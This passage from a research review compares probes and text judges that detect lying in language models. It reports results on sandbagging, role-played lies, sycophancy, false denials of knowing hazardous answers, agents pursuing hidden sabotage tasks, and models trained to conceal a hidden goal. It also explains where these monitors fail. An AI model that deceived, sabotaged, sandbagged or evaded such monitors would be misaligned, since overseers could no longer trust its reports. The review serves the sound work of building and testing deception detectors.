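| Best single probe, chosen on separate answers | 0.721 |
| Best deception type for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The benefit of training a probe on a specific type of deception varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a game where the model had to convince a user of something false, the generic probe had an AUC of 0.984, and the probe trained on the best-performing deception type had an AUC of 0.985. When the model deliberately underperformed on tests, a probe trained on concealment raised the AUC from 0.518 to 0.657.

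The largest gain came on MASK questions about known facts, where the generic probe scored 0.374 and a probe trained on giving a convenient answer under pressure scored 0.697. The generic probe's score is below 0.5, which means it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

One example suggests why the generic probe failed. The model was told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, but it answered a question about software faults truthfully. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may classify true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, the definition it learned is closer to "out of character" than to "false".

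### Why 0.797 is a ceiling

The researchers got 0.797 by running all the deception-type probes on each dataset and using the labels to pick the best score. A company monitoring a new model wouldn't have those labels, so it couldn't pick the best probe this way.

Picking the highest of several scores also favours probes that scored well by chance. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers. There, the AUC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the best of 16 independent useless probes would have an average AUC of about 0.64. The real probes often gave similar scores and most of the datasets were larger, so luck probably added less than 0.14 to the highest scores.

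Natarajan and colleagues checked whether the best probe's advantage was real by choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of trials, compared with 6.25% by chance, which means that much of the advantage is real. But choosing a probe this way still requires labelled examples of the deception it is meant to detect.

They also tested whether knowing the type of deception in advance is enough to choose a probe. They prompted the model to produce each of the 16 types and ran every probe on every type. The probe with the matching name beat the generic probe on 12 types. It ranked in the top three on eight types, compared with three expected by chance.

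The researchers overstate their result in concluding that the ceiling is achievable when the type is known. On half the types, at least three other probes did better than the matching one. The test also used instructed deception, which resembles what the probes were trained on.

The names don't correspond to 16 separate detectors either. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, white lies and three other types gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. Probes for concealment and overt lies, which a rubric would define quite differently, also fell into one group, though the scores in that group were less closely correlated.

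The 0.797 ceiling applies only to choosing among these probes. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the labels almost perfectly, but the generic contrast does not capture it.

The probes may have reached these near-perfect scores without detecting deception itself, because a probe can use anything that differs between the honest and deceptive answers in one dataset, such as a phrase or a type of request. In the smallest dataset, the held-out fifth is only about 11 answers. A team with labelled examples of the exact behaviour it fears can probably train a good probe for that dataset, but it still has to test the probe on other data.

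### Deceptive instructions with true answers

An instruction to deceive doesn't always produce a false answer. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer factual questions falsely. Depending on the model, 29 to 41% of the answers marked "deceptive" were not verified lies, because the model had answered correctly anyway.

The probes gave deceptive answers that were true much the same scores as false ones. For the largest model, the AUC was 1.000 when the deceptive answers were false and 0.998 when they were true. Under a rubric that labels false statements, every true answer the probe flagged would be a false positive.

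Kumar suggests that the probe may detect an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, or may only recognise that the prompt contained a certain kind of instruction. Kumar thinks the identical scores make the second explanation more likely. A monitor that detected intention would be valuable even when the answer was true, but one that detected only the instruction would miss cases where a model deceives without being told to.

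Kumar also trained probes on three kinds of deception and tested each probe on the other two kinds. The table gives the AUC for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Instructed false answers | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.147 is still informative, because reversing the probe's verdicts would raise it to 0.853. But researchers would need labelled lies of the new kind to know that they should reverse them. Choosing a better layer for the new dataset did not, on average, improve transfer.

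More varied training data helped when the definition stayed the same. Asking the largest model to write in styles such as pirate talk or sarcasm reduced the probe's mean AUC to 0.485. A probe trained on four of the eight styles scored 0.983 on the other four. Only part of this improvement came from the added variety, because the second experiment used a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921.

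### Instructed and spontaneous deception

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested more directly whether probes trained on instructed responses still work when the model isn't given instructions. Llama 3.1 70B received scenarios that contained a fact and a question about it. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to be honest, to invent something or to leave something out. In the spontaneous set, the prompt gave the model only an incentive to deceive.

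| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred slightly better. They scored 2 points lower than probes trained on the same kind of data as the test, while the drop in the other direction was 4 points.

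The figure of 0.893 is the best of the options Luikham tried, and it came from an unusual probe. Luikham trained it on activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and then applied it to the answers. The probe could learn only from the state that the instruction produced, not from a lie, yet it detected most spontaneous deception. The spontaneous prompts contained no such instruction, so this is some evidence against the view that these probes detect only the instruction.

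Telling one type of deception from another worked much less well. A classifier trained on instructed answers correctly identified 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions, although it recognised over 99% of honest answers. One trained on spontaneous answers identified 93% of the inventions and 77% of the omissions. Instructed examples are therefore unreliable for training a classifier to identify the type of deception, even if they work tolerably for a yes-or-no label.

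The two sets were also labelled differently. Instructed answers were labelled according to their prompts, while GPT-4.1 Mini labelled the spontaneous ones by judging their content. In a check of 120 responses, it agreed with a person on 85% for invention and 82% for omission. It sometimes marked an omission merely because the answer left out a detail, even one the user didn't need to know. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the change of definition rather than the lack of an instruction. Luikham tested only one model, in scenarios written by another model.

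### Tests that reverse the label

Some tests use a definition that gives the same sentence the opposite label. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. For Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the other four.

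The researchers then told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this test, a true statement counts as the lie, because the user expects a false one. They also collected cases of sycophancy, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored only about 0.55 on these two tests. The probe trained on the pretend-dishonesty test scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank them backwards.

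A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has a general representation of truthfulness that narrow training fails to find. The result shows rubric writers only that one classifier can learn several definitions if it sees examples of each. The joint probe had seen every kind of lie in the test, so its scores don't show how it would handle a new definition.

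Some of the failures may be due to how the probes were fitted. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.83 for transfer from truth to sycophancy when the probe could use only features that the two tasks share. It attributes weaker results, between 0.59 and 0.62, to ordinary probes that also learn features specific to their training task. However, the 0.83 comes from a Gemma model and the weaker results from Llama models, so the fitting method may not explain the whole gap.

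Denials of knowledge cause a similar problem. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four models. Liars' Bench defines a lie much as MASK does, by the model's own belief. In one of its datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knew.

On these denials, a probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B. A similar probe at a deeper layer ranked the answers well but detected none of the lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

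Al Zami and colleagues trained on role-play instead, including characters who know something and deny it. The AUC rose, but mainly because the new probe responded to the words of a denial. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 were denials, so a rule that flags every denial has an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations. When the researchers compared only answers that read "I do not know the answer", their main role-play probes for Llama did no better than randomly chosen weights might.

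Results were better with a probe that compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. It separated lies from identical honest denials clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The probe measures whether the model can answer the question, which is the part of the definition that the role-play probes had missed.

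### A narrower definition and far more data

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer. It avoids the dispute about intent by labelling only "knowing falsehoods". A transcript qualifies if the model's last answer asserts at least one statement the model believes to be false. Misleading but true statements do not count, and neither does intent to deceive that produces no falsehood.

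Their training dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, which differ in topic or format. Nearly all the labels are based on well-known facts or on evidence inside the transcript, such as a tool result that contradicts the answer. Annotators therefore don't have to find out what each model believes, and the same labels work for many models. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, treating another language model's judgements as correct.

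About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question. For example, a user asks whether the previous answer was accurate, and the model says "yes" or "no". The last reply can be honest even if the earlier answer was a lie, and vice versa, so the probe has to classify the last reply rather than detect dishonesty anywhere in the conversation.

The follow-up question also lets a narrow definition cover other kinds of misconduct. To monitor an AI agent for sabotage, the researchers ask after each step, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They insert the answers "yes" and "no" in turn and compare the probe's scores. If the agent has been pursuing a hidden task, "no" is a knowing falsehood, even if the sabotage involved no statement. This resembles the questioning Smith and colleagues proposed, and it would also work for the letting agency's flood.

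| Test | What the probe had to detect | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Steps taken after an agent began a hidden task | 0.987 for the best probe |
| BashArena | The same, in computer administration | 0.980 for the best probe |
| Political questions | False answers from models developed in China | At least 0.98, except for the smallest model |
| Hidden goals | False denials by eight specially trained models | 0.63 to 0.997 |

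The best text monitors that saw only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976 on the first two tests. On hidden goals, probes had no clear advantage over the simpler method of comparing the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no", which gave a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the most complex probe.

The wording of the question now serves partly as a rubric. On BashArena, the general question caused false alarms in long sessions, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. On SHADE-Arena, changing the question moved the AUC by up to 0.33 for the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 for Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more.

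One of the specially trained models shows how hard it is to say what a model believes. It recommended a fictional computing company to business customers and denied doing so, but behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The denials to free users were arguably true, because the model was not trying to promote the company in those conversations.

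Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether the amount or the variety of data explains their results. More transcripts helped all the way up to the full dataset, although the last fourfold increase raised the AUC of the largest Qwen model by no more than 0.01. Drawing the same number of transcripts from more families hardly changed the AUC. With 39,000 transcripts, going from 14 families to 28 changed it by at most 0.005.

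This is weaker evidence against variety than it seems. Nineteen of the 28 families use follow-up questions, as the test does, so a small random selection will usually include at least one family with that format. The families also define a falsehood the same way, so adding more of them doesn't add new definitions.

The researchers ran no experiment that changed the definition. Their work differs from Natarajan and colleagues' in its definition, the size of the models, the design of the probes, the follow-up questions and the amount of data, which was about 200 facts per training set in the earlier study. The narrower definition made it easier to collect many reliable labels, but its effect on how well the probes transfer is unknown. To measure that effect, researchers could label the same transcripts once for knowing falsehoods and once for misleading omissions, then train identical probes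 on each set of labels.

### Classifiers that read only the text

Text classifiers for truthfulness have been studied for longer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that invite common misconceptions. Its rubric counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so a statement that holds only within astrology is false. Any answer that makes no false claim counts as truthful, including "no comment".

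TruthfulQA trained a version of GPT-3 to judge whether answers were true, using about 22,000 answers labelled true or false. The judge matched human labels on 90 to 96% of answers from models it had not seen in training. It also matched them on 90% of answers from UnifiedQA, which has a different design and style.

Accuracy was similar, at 89.5%, on answers written by a person, but this is less impressive because 94% of those answers were true, so labelling every answer "true" would have been more accurate. The judge was also trained on reference answers to the same questions, so the tests measured transfer to new answers, not to new subjects.

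*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) tested later judges on answers from Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models in five languages. The annotators used a slightly different rubric. They gave yes-or-no labels instead of scores and had to check any extra claims in long answers, which the older models seldom produced. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human labels.

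| Judge and training data | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, English | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, English | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B, English and translations | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The original labels carried over fairly well to newer models in English, despite the changed rubric. Language was a bigger obstacle, and the older judge was of little use in Basque. A stronger model helped, and adding machine-translated training data helped further.

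The rule that counts "no comment" as truthful distorted some comparisons. Annotators rated 58% of one untuned Llama model's Spanish answers truthful, compared with 36% of its English ones, but only 67% of the Spanish answers gave any information, compared with 98% in English. The model scored higher in Spanish because it avoided the question more often, not because it was more truthful.

Current LLM judges need no such training. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), GPT-5.1 received the relevant policy facts and labelled lies in dialogues. Its kappa with human labels was 0.799 on the 30 items used to develop its instructions and 0.831 on 30 items from new conditions. Agreement did not drop in this sample, but with so few items the margin of error is more than 0.2 either way, so a sizeable drop is still possible.

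A judge that reads only text cannot settle a case that depends on what the model knows. If a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, the denial counts as truthful under TruthfulQA's rubric but as a lie under Liars' Bench's. A judge that reproduced TruthfulQA's labels perfectly would therefore label all 125 of Llama's false denials as truthful. Rewriting the judge's rubric would not be enough to catch them, because an honest denial can use exactly the same words. According to Al Zami and colleagues, an LLM judge was the strongest detector on Liars' Bench overall but could not detect these lies.
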